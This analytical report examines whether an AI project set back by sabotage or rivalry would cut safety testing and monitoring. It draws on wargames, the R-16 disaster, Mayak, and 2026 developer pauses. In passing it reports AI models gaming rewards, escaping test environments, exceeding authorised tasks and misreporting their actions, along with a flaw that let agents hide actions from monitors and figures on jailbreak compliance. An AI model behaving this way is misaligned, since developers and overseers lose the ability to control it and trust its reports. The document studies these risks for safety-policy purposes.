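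An example with invented numbers shows how rewards affect whether a manager who is behind takes risks. Suppose coming first is worth 10 to her. A safe strategy gives her a 5 percent chance of coming first and no chance of coming last, so it is worth 0.5. A risky strategy gives her a 20 percent chance of coming first and a 30 percent chance of coming last. If she loses nothing by coming last, the risky strategy is worth 2, and she chooses it. If coming last means losing a job worth 6, the risky strategy is worth only 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, and she chooses the safe one.

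A government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest for good faces rewards as steep as these. If it also thinks defeat is intolerable, a bad failure adds little further penalty, so a setback could make it reckless. The same setback could make a government careful if it could survive second place but not a public disaster, because its position is closer to that of the manager who fears for her job.

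### Teams and laboratory players

Most of this evidence concerns individuals, and the evidence on teams is less clear. *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* studied professional teams that competed in two stages from unequal starting positions. In theory, the teams behind would take more risk in the final stage because they had nothing to lose, and the leaders might sabotage their rivals to protect their lead. The results supported neither prediction. This is only one study of one kind of contest, but it shows that falling behind doesn't always lead teams to take more risk.

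The idealised AI race experiment mentioned earlier, in which participants who fell behind tended towards unsafe development, comes closest to the choice a damaged project would face. But the participants risked only a simulated disaster, and they were ordinary people without the advisers, rules and staff that influence a national leader's decisions.

### Games about AI rivalry

Strategy games model the politics more closely. *Intelligence Rising*, which researchers have run since 2020, typically has four teams playing technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports the developers' main lessons from dozens of sessions. In the games, governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system, and the developers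 say this concern has grown over the years.

In the previous section's models, a project that has fallen behind can cut corners or accept defeat. Players of *Intelligence Rising* found another option, attacking the leader. A sabotaged project that fell behind might do the same, and put its effort into slowing its rival instead of rebuilding hastily.

In the sessions, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it and made relations between the players less stable. This agrees with the computer model of strikes on compute, but it doesn't show whether the victims dropped safety work to catch up. They may have had little safety work to drop, since the companies in the game often stressed safety to governments but neglected it internally, with or without an attack.

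RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about sabotage. It explores when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the players' tolerance for risk. The game focuses mostly on the decision to attack, and less on what a victim does with its project afterwards. RAND presents its findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they are more useful for suggesting ideas than for testing them.

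RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers another set of exercises, in which the players took the side under attack. In seven two-hour sessions between June 2025 and April 2026, the players, who included former federal officials, acted as American policymakers. In the scripted scenario, China exploits public anger about AI and then physically attacks AI infrastructure, so no player decided whether to attack.

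The players struggled to work out who was responsible and to agree on a response in time, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart. A real government might have the same trouble, and the uncertainty could delay any decision to race. The players did not get as far as a reckless rebuild, but two hours is only long enough to study the first days of a crisis, and construction would take place over the following year.

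*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a related exercise that did not centre on sabotage. Players who saw an advantage in moving first wanted aggressive action that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Like the trailing fund managers, they were more willing to take risks when they thought first place was worth much more than second.

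Not every team that was behind in these games played boldly. *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX* is an informal discussion of a tabletop exercise in which China was in a weak position. One commentator thought the China team could have been more aggressive. He had in mind pushing for a deal early on, which would have been bold without being careless.

Researchers use such games because they lack real cases. Nuclear strategists have long used them too, according to an article in War on the Rocks, because no two states have fought a nuclear war. Much of a game's value, according to the article, lies in how and why players reach their decisions. A game can therefore reveal an option that analysts had overlooked, or an argument that persuades people under pressure.

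A wargame can't show how often a real leader who fell behind would choose to skip safety work. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, note that human players are idiosyncratic and that repeating a game removes only part of the problem. Repetition also doesn't correct unrealistic rules. If the designers decide that skipping safety work speeds up a project by a third, players will respond to that number whether or not it is realistic. Players also know that the game will end in a few hours, so they never have to live with an accident or explain it to anyone.

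### The R-16 explosion

On 24 October 1960, a Soviet R-16 missile exploded on its launch pad at the Baikonur test site. The Soviet Union was then behind in the missile race. Its only intercontinental missile, the R-7, took many hours to prepare and needed enormous launch pads. A design bureau under Mikhail Yangel developed the R-16 as a more practical weapon. Its fuel and oxidiser didn't have to be kept extremely cold, so crews could load them well before launch. But both were toxic, and they ignited on contact with each other.

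Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the country's new missile forces, ran the test and was under pressure to launch before 7 November, the anniversary of the 1917 revolution. The crew fuelled the missile on 23 October. That evening an electrical fault broke the wrong seals between the tanks and the engines, and fuel began to leak. The propellants were corrosive, so the crew had about two days to launch before the missile would need a major overhaul.

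Nedelin and the commission overseeing the test decided to repair the missile with its tanks full, though the safe course was to drain them first. Nedelin had a chair placed close to the pad and sat there during the work, which encouraged others who had no job there to stay.

About half an hour before the planned launch, technicians were still working on the missile. A device that controlled the order of events in flight had stopped in the wrong position after earlier tests. As the crew reset it, the device sent the signal that started the second-stage engine. The signal would normally have had no effect, but to save time the crew had already connected the missile's batteries and opened the seals. The engine's flame burned through the first stage below it and set fire to more than 100 tonnes of propellant.

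The official count was at least 74 dead, including Nedelin, and some later estimates exceed 120. The fire also killed two of Yangel's deputies and the chief designer of the guidance system, people the program could not quickly replace. Yangel survived because he had gone to a bunker to smoke.

The next R-16 flew on 2 February 1961, 101 days after the explosion. Draining and repairing the first missile would probably have taken weeks. If it had taken six weeks, trying to save that time more than doubled the delay.

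The gamble may still have made sense for the schedule. Suppose the safe option meant a six-week delay, while the shortcut meant no delay if it worked and about 14 weeks if the rocket exploded. The shortcut would save time on average as long as the chance of an explosion was below about 42 percent. An official who counted only weeks might well have taken it, and many crews have probably taken similar shortcuts that nobody remembers because nothing exploded. The accident also did not ruin the program, since the R-16 entered service within about a year.

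The calculation leaves out deaths, which are the main reason not to take such a risk. It also assumes that the program can try again. A hurried AI project might recover from a failed training run or a leak in much the same way, but it might not get a second attempt after a severe loss of control.

### Organisations, and victims of attack

A weightlifter chooses a weight and then has to lift it, but a state AI project divides these roles among several people. A head of government might set the deadline, managers would choose which tests to drop, and engineers would know best which of those tests mattered. The government is behind a foreign rival, while a manager is behind schedule and may fear dismissal more than a foreign victory. Staff can restrain a reckless leader if they are able to refuse orders. At Baikonur, refusal was very difficult because the most senior officer present had approved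 the shortcut and was sitting beside the missile.

The cause of the setback also matters. An athlete or fund manager who falls behind usually learns something discouraging about their own ability. A leading AI project that loses a data centre has lost chips, but its researchers are as good as before. It has less reason to think it can't win, so it is more like the lifters just behind the leaders than those at the bottom. But its managers can blame the enemy for the delay, so they have less need to gamble to save their reputations.

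A sabotaged project also has to plan for another attack. It may rush to finish before the attacker returns, or it may put protection ahead of speed, as Iran did.

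## Which safety work a hurried AI developer can cut

A sabotaged project that rushes can save at most the time its safety work was taking. The tests that developers run just before a release take weeks or a few months. Some safeguards slow research throughout, and a project could save more time by dropping those.

### What each kind of work costs

A developer of the most advanced AI does its safety work in roughly this order, though the stages overlap.

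| Safety work | Main cost | Would outsiders notice if it stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on data and training tasks | Weeks of specialists' time, sometimes repeated training | No |
| Alignment training | Compute and staff during training | Partly, from how the system behaves |
| Capability tests | Weeks of expert work | Only if the developer usually publishes results |
| Adversarial testing | Weeks or months of skilled people's time | Hardly, if the developer only shortens it |
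| Outside review | Staff time and waiting for findings | Yes, the reviewers would |
| Monitoring of internal use | Compute at all times, and staff on call | No |
| Staged release | Lost revenue and part of a lead | Yes, if the system goes on sale |

Much of a modern system's training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. A badly designed task rewards cheating, so developers check their tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some idea of the time involved. In February 2026 the company, which makes the Claude models, threw away three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them.

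Nobody outside Anthropic would have known if it had skipped that freeze. Such checks can also weaken without anyone deciding to drop them. The company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them, and its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks to learn what happens without the checks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards.

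A hurried developer can't drop alignment training altogether, because a system that ignores instructions is of little use, but it can accept less reliable results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model, refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it. Astra's predecessor refused 59 percent, and OpenAI had released it with other safeguards in place.

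A hurried developer can shorten both capability tests and adversarial testing and still report that it did them. Both depend more on scarce experts than on compute. Capability tests measure what a system can do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human help, and on 1 September it announced that further tests had confirmed this. In adversarial testing, people try to make the system misbehave. OpenAI says outside experts had about six weeks to do this with early versions of o1, a 2024 model.

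These tests miss some serious faults. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models later showed. The danger of dropping a test therefore depends on how good the test was.

Outside reviewers can find what the developer's own staff overlooked. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reviewers need access and staff time but little compute. They would notice if the developer stopped inviting them, though a developer that had made its project secret might not care.

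OpenAI also runs automated monitors that inspect its models' reasoning and actions, and it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitors use roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the models they monitor. Switching the monitors off would free that compute immediately, and nobody outside the company would see the change.

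In a staged release, a developer gives a small group access before everyone else. This uses little compute but can take a lot of time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A government that wanted a system only for its own use would have no public release to delay.

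### A four-month setback

Suppose a project plans nine months of development and three months of testing, with a fixed deadline at month 12. An attack during development delays it by four months. With full testing, it finishes at month 16. If it drops all the testing, it finishes at month 13, which is still a month late. To meet the deadline, it would also have to develop faster or settle for a weaker system.

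The table repeats the calculation for other setbacks. The last two columns replace the deadline with a rival equally likely to finish at any time between months 10 and 20.

| Setback | Finish with testing | Finish without testing | Deadline met without testing? | Chance of beating the rival with testing | Chance without testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 9 | Yes | 80% | 100% |
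| 2 months | Month 14 | Month 11 | Yes | 60% | 90% |
| 4 months | Month 16 | Month 13 | No, 1 month late | 40% | 70% |
| 6 months | Month 18 | Month 15 | No, 3 months late | 20% | 50% |
| 12 months | Month 24 | Month 21 | No, 9 months late | 0% | 0% |

A developer with a fixed deadline is most tempted to cut testing after a small setback. For example, a project with three months of planned testing that loses two months can get back on schedule by cutting the testing to one month. If it loses a year instead, it would be nine months late even with no testing at all, so it has little to gain from the cut.

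In a race against a rival, however, skipping the tests adds 30 percentage points to the project's chance of winning whether it has lost two months or six, because nobody knows when the rival will finish. The developer can therefore be as tempted to skip them after a medium setback as after a small one. After a year's setback, the project has no chance of winning even if it skips the tests, so the temptation disappears.

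A real project would usually save less than three months by skipping tests. Developers do some testing while training continues, as OpenAI did with o1, so dropping it saves less time than the testing takes. Skipping tests can also delay the project later if a fault forces the developer to repeat work.

However, the timing of the attack could make the shortcut more attractive. If the attack came at the end of month 9 and the weights survived, the developer could start using a finished but untested system three months earlier than planned.

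### Safeguards that slow every stage

Final tests take about the same time however long development lasted. Monitoring uses a share of the compute throughout development, so a developer with more work left saves more compute by dropping it.

Suppose monitoring adds 20 percent to all the compute a project uses, and progress is proportional to compute. Switching monitoring off would let the project do nine months of development in seven and a half. If the four-month setback came at the very start, the project could drop both monitoring and testing and finish after 11½ months, just inside its deadline. With 36 months of development left, switching off monitoring alone would save six months. A large setback that destroyed much of the project's earlier work would therefore make switching off monitoring more valuable, but it would make the final tests hardly worth cutting.

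Six months is an upper limit, because OpenAI's 20 percent applies only to the work it monitors and varies widely between tasks. Isolation may cause longer delays. In summer 2026 OpenAI began requiring that code written by its models run in sealed environments, and it kept many experiments on hold until it could move them there. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how long the delays were. The time probably mattered more than the money. Fortune (2026) cites experts who thought OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the incident that prompted the changes.

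Most of the work of isolating an AI system comes at setup. A project that already had isolation would gain little by removing it, while one rebuilding on new hardware could save time by leaving it out. But the rebuilding project would have a selfish reason to include it, since the barriers and logs that contain an AI system also hinder saboteurs.

Limits on using AI for AI research could become the safeguard of this kind that slows developers most. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Under that rule, a company that trained a new frontier model every four months would lose the newest model's help for about 12 percent of each cycle. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, or half to three-quarters of the cycle. The slowdown would be smaller than those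 shares suggest, because developers could keep using older models and Anthropic exempts safety research. But the more research AI systems do, the more a hurried state would gain by ignoring such a rule.

### How developers behave under competitive pressure

Even without sabotage, competition has reportedly led developers to shorten their tests. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week that May to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

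In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with the six months testers had for GPT-4. The drop looks less dramatic if the newer models were smaller advances on systems OpenAI had already tested, and the company said automation had made its testing quicker. Still, one tester called the change reckless.

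A developer that tests for only a week can recover at most a week by skipping the tests. Firms that have been racing for years may therefore have less left to cut than the developer in the three-month example. After sabotage, such a firm would have to save time elsewhere, perhaps by cutting monitoring or its checks on training.

Some developers account for competition in their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, saying it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism and that the new framework made testing for disinformation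 voluntary. A setback alone would not trigger the clause, but a sabotaged developer could invoke it if its attacker then released a dangerous system.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 by removing a commitment to pause development from its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy required a pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic explained the change by citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A developer with such a policy would be least obliged to pause just after sabotage had wiped out its lead.

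### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless slowed down several times in 2026.

| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | About four months |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its RL tasks | About a month |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL on unreleased models | Several weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
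| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Longer than two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer giving up a finished product. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model went beyond its authorised tasks and sometimes misreported its own actions. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT, so customers and rivals could see what it gave up.

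Anthropic's six-week delay at the end of the year was large compared with its lead. Amodei said that only a few months usually separate the American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Amodei added that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

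Outsiders can't confirm all of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company kept releasing products. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay to investors as a business risk in October, before its stock market listing. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Investors didn't seem to mind. The shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement, although some funds had to buy them that day because the stock was joining major indexes.

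Most of the summer and autumn pauses also followed incidents in which the companies' own models broke out of their limits. A company in that position has commercial and legal reasons to stop, whatever its rivals are doing. Anthropic says no incident prompted its six-week delay, so that delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint.

The pauses are evidence that a developer in a close race won't always choose speed. OpenAI paused without waiting for its main rival to do the same. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, although Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training.

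But both companies were leading the field or close to it, and neither had just lost a year of progress to an enemy attack. Amodei also rejects stopping altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A leader who believed that could accept a six-week pause and still refuse one after an authoritarian rival had bombed his data centres.

### Chip export controls as an imposed setback

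The United States has tried to slow a rival's AI developers without attacking them. In October 2022 it barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it also barred weaker versions that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. It loosened the rules in late 2025. Export controls reduce the supply of new chips but leave existing data centres running, so they resemble an attack on chip supply more than a strike on data centres.

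The clearest response was greater efficiency. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model called V3 in December 2024 after training it on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had built for China with slower connections between them. DeepSeek made up for this in several ways:

- The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text.
- DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than longer ones.
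- Its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage the traffic between chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. The chip shortage probably pushed DeepSeek towards cheaper training methods, though every developer wants to cut training costs.

DeepSeek also published its models' weights, as did Alibaba and several other Chinese developers. This suits a company short of chips, because customers can run the model on their own chips. Once anyone can download the weights, however, the developer loses several of the safeguards listed earlier, because it can't stage the release, monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. But Meta, which had no shortage of chips, published its weights too, and open release also wins users and attracts engineers.

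In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that its tests of three DeepSeek models had found weak safeguards. When testers used a common trick for getting round them, the most secure of the three models complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. When the models worked as agents, it was also 12 times more likely than the American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it was given.

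The chip shortage may not be why DeepSeek's R1 model had weak safeguards. In a January 2025 test by the network company Cisco, R1 blocked none of 50 harmful prompts, and Meta's Llama 3.1 blocked only 4 percent of them. Meta had some of the largest stocks of AI chips in the world, so a shortage can't explain its result.

Comparing DeepSeek before and after the controls is impossible, because the company was only founded in 2023. Chinese rules also require developers to test public chatbots for forbidden political content, so a Chinese company may put its effort into tests that American evaluators don't count. In September 2025, while still short of chips, DeepSeek improved its disclosure by publishing safety tests of R1 in the journal *Nature*. DeepSeek rated the model about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o without additional filters, and safer with them.

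A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for skipping this kind of test, which needs little compute. A shortage of time would be a better one, and a company trying to catch up is short of time with or without export controls. The controls may have added to that pressure by putting Chinese developers further behind, but nobody knows how far behind they would have been without them. The controls also didn't destroy anything or kill anyone, so they are weak evidence of what a government would demand of its engineers after an attack.

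## Secrecy and security-service control of a rebuilt project

After an attack, a government may decide that a private company can't guard an AI project and put soldiers or an intelligence service in charge. The new managers would have good reasons to keep the work secret, but secrecy would hinder safety review, which needs people who can examine a system, report its faults and make someone act on them.

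The best-documented warning is Mayak, the complex in the Ural Mountains where the Soviet Union made plutonium for its first atomic bomb. Mayak was a rushed, secret project in a country that had fallen behind, but nobody had sabotaged it. It therefore shows what haste and secrecy can do together, but not that an attack would cause haste or secrecy.

### How an attack leads to secrecy

Iraq hid its nuclear work after Osirak, and Iran moved centrifuges underground after 2020. A sabotaged AI project would have similar reasons for secrecy. Publishing the location of its surviving chips would help the attacker choose the next target, and a detailed safety report might reveal weaknesses a saboteur could use. If the attack was covert, investigators would suspect an insider and start screening the staff.

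No AI project is known to have been rebuilt under security-service control after sabotage, so the effects on safety review can only be inferred. A security service is blamed when secrets leak, but rarely when a tester misses a fault, so it will tend to refuse access in doubtful cases. Outside testers would probably lose access first. The remaining staff might each know only one part of the system, and an engineer who asked for a delay could seem to be helping the enemy. Managers could classify an accident instead of explaining it, especially if the head of government mainly asked them when the project would be finished.

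### Mayak's schedule and its workers

Stalin wanted an atomic bomb by 1948 and put Lavrenti Beria, who had run his secret police, in charge of the effort. *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* (Kosenko, 2010) describes the Mayak plutonium plant from the viewpoint of a doctor who treated people it had harmed, and draws heavily on memoirs and interviews. By October 1947, 42,000 people worked on the site, many of them soldiers and prisoners. The first reactor started in June 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, later than Stalin had demanded but about five years earlier than the Americans had expected.

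Mayak's managers harmed their workers' health to keep up this pace. They had loaded all their uranium into the first reactor, so they had no spare fuel when its aluminium pipes corroded. In January 1949 Beria and three colleagues decided to save the uranium. Workers took out 39,000 intensely radioactive pieces of fuel and sorted them by hand. Kosenko thinks it is impossible to estimate their doses even roughly.

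Secrecy made the harm harder to treat. The site's medical department could not see workers' dose records until 1954. Before then, supervisors told the doctors by word of mouth that a patient might have received too much radiation.

Researchers have since reconstructed the doses of most regular staff. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* (Azizova, Bannikova and colleagues, 2018) covers 22,377 people who started at the main plants between 1948 and 1982. The table gives their average dose of gamma radiation from outside the body, in sieverts (Sv), a unit that reflects the harm radiation does to living tissue. International guidelines now limit workers to an average of 0.02 Sv a year.

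| Period | Average dose per year | Compared with today's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 0.3 Sv | 15 times |
| 1960 | 0.05 Sv | 2.5 times |
| After 1980 | about 0.008 Sv | Less than half |

About 17 percent of these workers received more than 1 Sv over their careers. The study probably leaves out many of the soldiers and prisoners who did the dirtiest work. A former employee whom Kosenko quotes recalled soldiers cleaning up radioactive spills in shifts of 10 to 20 minutes. New soldiers replaced them after three months, when they had received roughly 0.45 Sv.

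Mayak's safety rules did little to limit radiation exposure. *Analysis of Chronic Radiation Sickness Cases in the Population* (Kossenko, Akleyev and colleagues, 1994) gives the annual limit from 1948 as 0.3 Sv, which is the dose the average worker received in 1951. Kosenko's later account puts the limit at about half that. The report's American editor adds that some scientists admitted leaving their dosimeters at home when they expected high exposure. He also heard that some official records showed a dose at or just below the limit when the true dose was higher.

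The average radiation dose to Mayak's workers fell by five-sixths between 1951 and 1960, although the plant was still secret. Its managers were therefore able to protect workers better despite the secrecy, once they had more experience and, probably, less need to hurry. Some of the early harm also came from ignorance, because nobody in the country had run such a plant before.

Pressure to meet production targets could also create dangers. On 15 March 1953 a shift supervisor poured plutonium solution from two containers into a third, which already held five litres that nobody had recorded. The combined plutonium started a chain reaction, and the supervisor survived but lost both legs. An unnamed nuclear official later said that managers kept hidden reserves of plutonium to make up for losses that might anger their superiors. If he was right, the supervisor did not know about the five litres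 because managers were afraid of missing a target. In an AI project, managers with the same fear might hide a failed test from the people who decide whether to use the system.

### The Techa river and the 1957 explosion

Mayak's designers planned to release no more than 10 curies of radioactive waste a day into the Techa, a small river beside the plant. A curie is roughly the radioactivity of one gram of radium. According to Kosenko, the plant actually released about 4,300 curies a day. Officials justified the absence of meters at the outlet by the need for secrecy.

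About 28,000 people lived in villages along the river, and many of them drank from it. Nobody measured the radioactivity of the water until July 1951, two and a half years after the releases began. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, date about 98 percent of the releases to between December 1949 and November 1951, so most of the waste had probably entered the river before the first measurements.

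Once the plant's managers knew about the contamination, they began sending the waste to a lake on the site. But secrecy still kept them from protecting the villagers. The authorities banned the use of river water, but the orders were secret. They told villagers that the water carried bacteria, which few believed. In 1953, collective farms installed pumps to irrigate thousands of hectares from the river. The authorities moved about 7,500 people away between 1953 and 1961, but Standring and colleagues note that these villagers had already received most of their dose. Doctors diagnosed 940 people along the river with chronic radiation sickness but did not tell them the cause.

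Mayak's worst single accident happened on 29 September 1957, four years after Beria's fall. According to Cochran, Norris and Suokko's *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (1993), the plant stored its most radioactive waste in underground tanks that needed constant cooling. Some instruments failed, and the radiation was too strong for anyone to repair them. The cooling water also became contaminated faster than the plant could clean it, so operators began cooling the tanks only part of the time. The cooling failed in a tank that no instrument was monitoring, the waste dried out, and the remaining salts exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT.

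Most of the waste fell near the tank, but a radioactive cloud contaminated an area where 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved soldiers out of a nearby barracks within about ten hours. They took at least a week to evacuate the three worst-affected villages, and did not tell the residents why they had to leave. About eight months later they began to move another 6,500 people, who had been eating contaminated food in the meantime.

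The minister responsible for Mayak recalled that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called him in a rage. Foreign guests were due in Moscow for the fortieth anniversary of the revolution, and Khrushchev threatened to punish everyone involved. Officials who expect that reaction have little reason to report a smaller fault early.

The Soviet government revealed the details only in 1989, although the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev had written about the accident in 1976. The secrecy also kept engineers elsewhere from learning how the tank had failed. The United States also stored radioactive waste in underground tanks at Hanford, its plutonium complex in Washington state.

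### The Manhattan Project

The American effort to build the first atomic bombs was also secret, under military control and in a hurry, because its leaders feared that Germany was ahead. But it had a strong safety organisation from early on. In 1942 the project's laboratory in Chicago set up a health division under the radiologist Robert Stone. Its staff gave workers film badges to record their radiation exposure, and doctors monitored their blood. The project's daily limit was about 0.001 Sv, the same as the limit Kossenko and colleagues give for the Soviet Union in 1948, but American managers took it more seriously than Soviet managers did.

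*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that average external doses were substantially higher at Mayak than at Hanford, though its comparison is not limited to the war years. Kosenko repeats an American claim that only one person died of radiation sickness in the making of the first bombs. That person was the physicist Harry Daghlian, whose accident happened in August 1945. Another physicist, Louis Slotin, died after a similar accident nine months later.

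Secrecy still caused mistakes in the American project. The Army told workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, very little about the uranium they were purifying. They knew how much dry uranium they could safely keep in one place, but they were storing large amounts in solution and did not know that water makes a chain reaction easier to start. A visiting physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory noticed the danger, and Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman, who later described the episode, to explain the physics. He was told to say that the laboratory could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there understood how the material behaved. The Army then let him explain it, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

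People outside the project had nobody to speak for them in this way. Hanford released large amounts of radioactive iodine in the 1940s, partly because wartime haste shortened the time it stored used fuel before processing. The government did not disclose the scale until 1986. Doctors working for the project and its successor also injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947, mostly without asking for their consent. The safety organisation protected workers whose exposure it measured and whom the project needed, but it did much less for people who did not know the project existed.

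### Secrecy and AI safety research

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a secret AI project would repeat some of these problems. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he expects developers to hide their first human-level systems for months while using them to build more powerful ones. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the systems could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

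Kokotajlo expects the White House to be involved, partly because a company that kept the president informed would have less to fear from a whistleblower. The president would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor than as someone with a useful warning. Officials would also hesitate to consult outside experts, since each one might leak. He thinks the most likely result is a system that pursues the wrong goals while the people in charge believe it is safe. If the system worked as intended, he worries that the small group in charge could use it to seize power.

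His argument doesn't depend on sabotage, but an attack would make several of its assumptions more plausible. The government would already be involved and would have recently seen what an enemy could do with inside information.

Strict security may also slow safety research more than it slows work on making AI more capable. Staff would need approval to run experiments, and fewer of them could use the newest model. Much safety research needs wide access because it involves trying many things on the most capable model to see how it misbehaves. Staff could also take less data out of the secure area, which could hinder researchers who study a model's internal calculations, because the data they collect could reveal part of its weights.

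Capability researchers also need the newest model, and nobody has measured whether they or safety researchers would lose more time. Even if the rules slowed both groups equally, managers with a deadline would probably grant exceptions to the people whose work helped meet it.

A project that lets fewer people test a system is less likely to find a given fault. If each of *n* testers independently has the same small chance *p* of finding it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

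| Number of testers | Common fault (*p* = 1 in 100) | Rare fault (*p* = 1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 95% | 3% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Kokotajlo wants developers to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to their internal models. A group of 300 testers would be almost as likely to find the common fault, and a government could plausibly give that many people security clearances. Only a much larger group would be likely to find the rare fault. But testers are never fully independent. Colleagues with the same training and manager tend to overlook the same things, so 300 employees would be less likely to find a fault than 300 people from different institutions.

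### The case for secrecy

Security can also make a project safer. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is further ahead can take more safety precautions without being overtaken. Theft of the model weights could wipe out that lead in a day. A project that expects to keep its lead has more time for testing. A well-guarded project is also harder to sabotage again.

This argument supports guarding the weights more strongly than it supports hiding what the system can do. Kokotajlo used to think that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government would find out through spying. The Manhattan Project hid its work from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union, which had informants at Los Alamos. If Kokotajlo is right, a project that hides its progress loses outside review and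 gains little. But he says he is not confident, and a sabotaged project has an added reason for secrecy. Its attacker may have struck because it feared the project's progress, so news of a quick recovery could provoke another attack.

A single state project could be more careful than a company if its government gave it time, but a government is least likely to do that just after an attack. Another argument for secrecy is that such a project would have no product launches, impatient customers or domestic competitors to rush it. Reports of hurried testing at OpenAI suggest that these commercial pressures are real. But governments can also rush a project, as happened at Mayak, which had no customers or domestic competitors but whose managers hurried because Stalin wanted a bomb.

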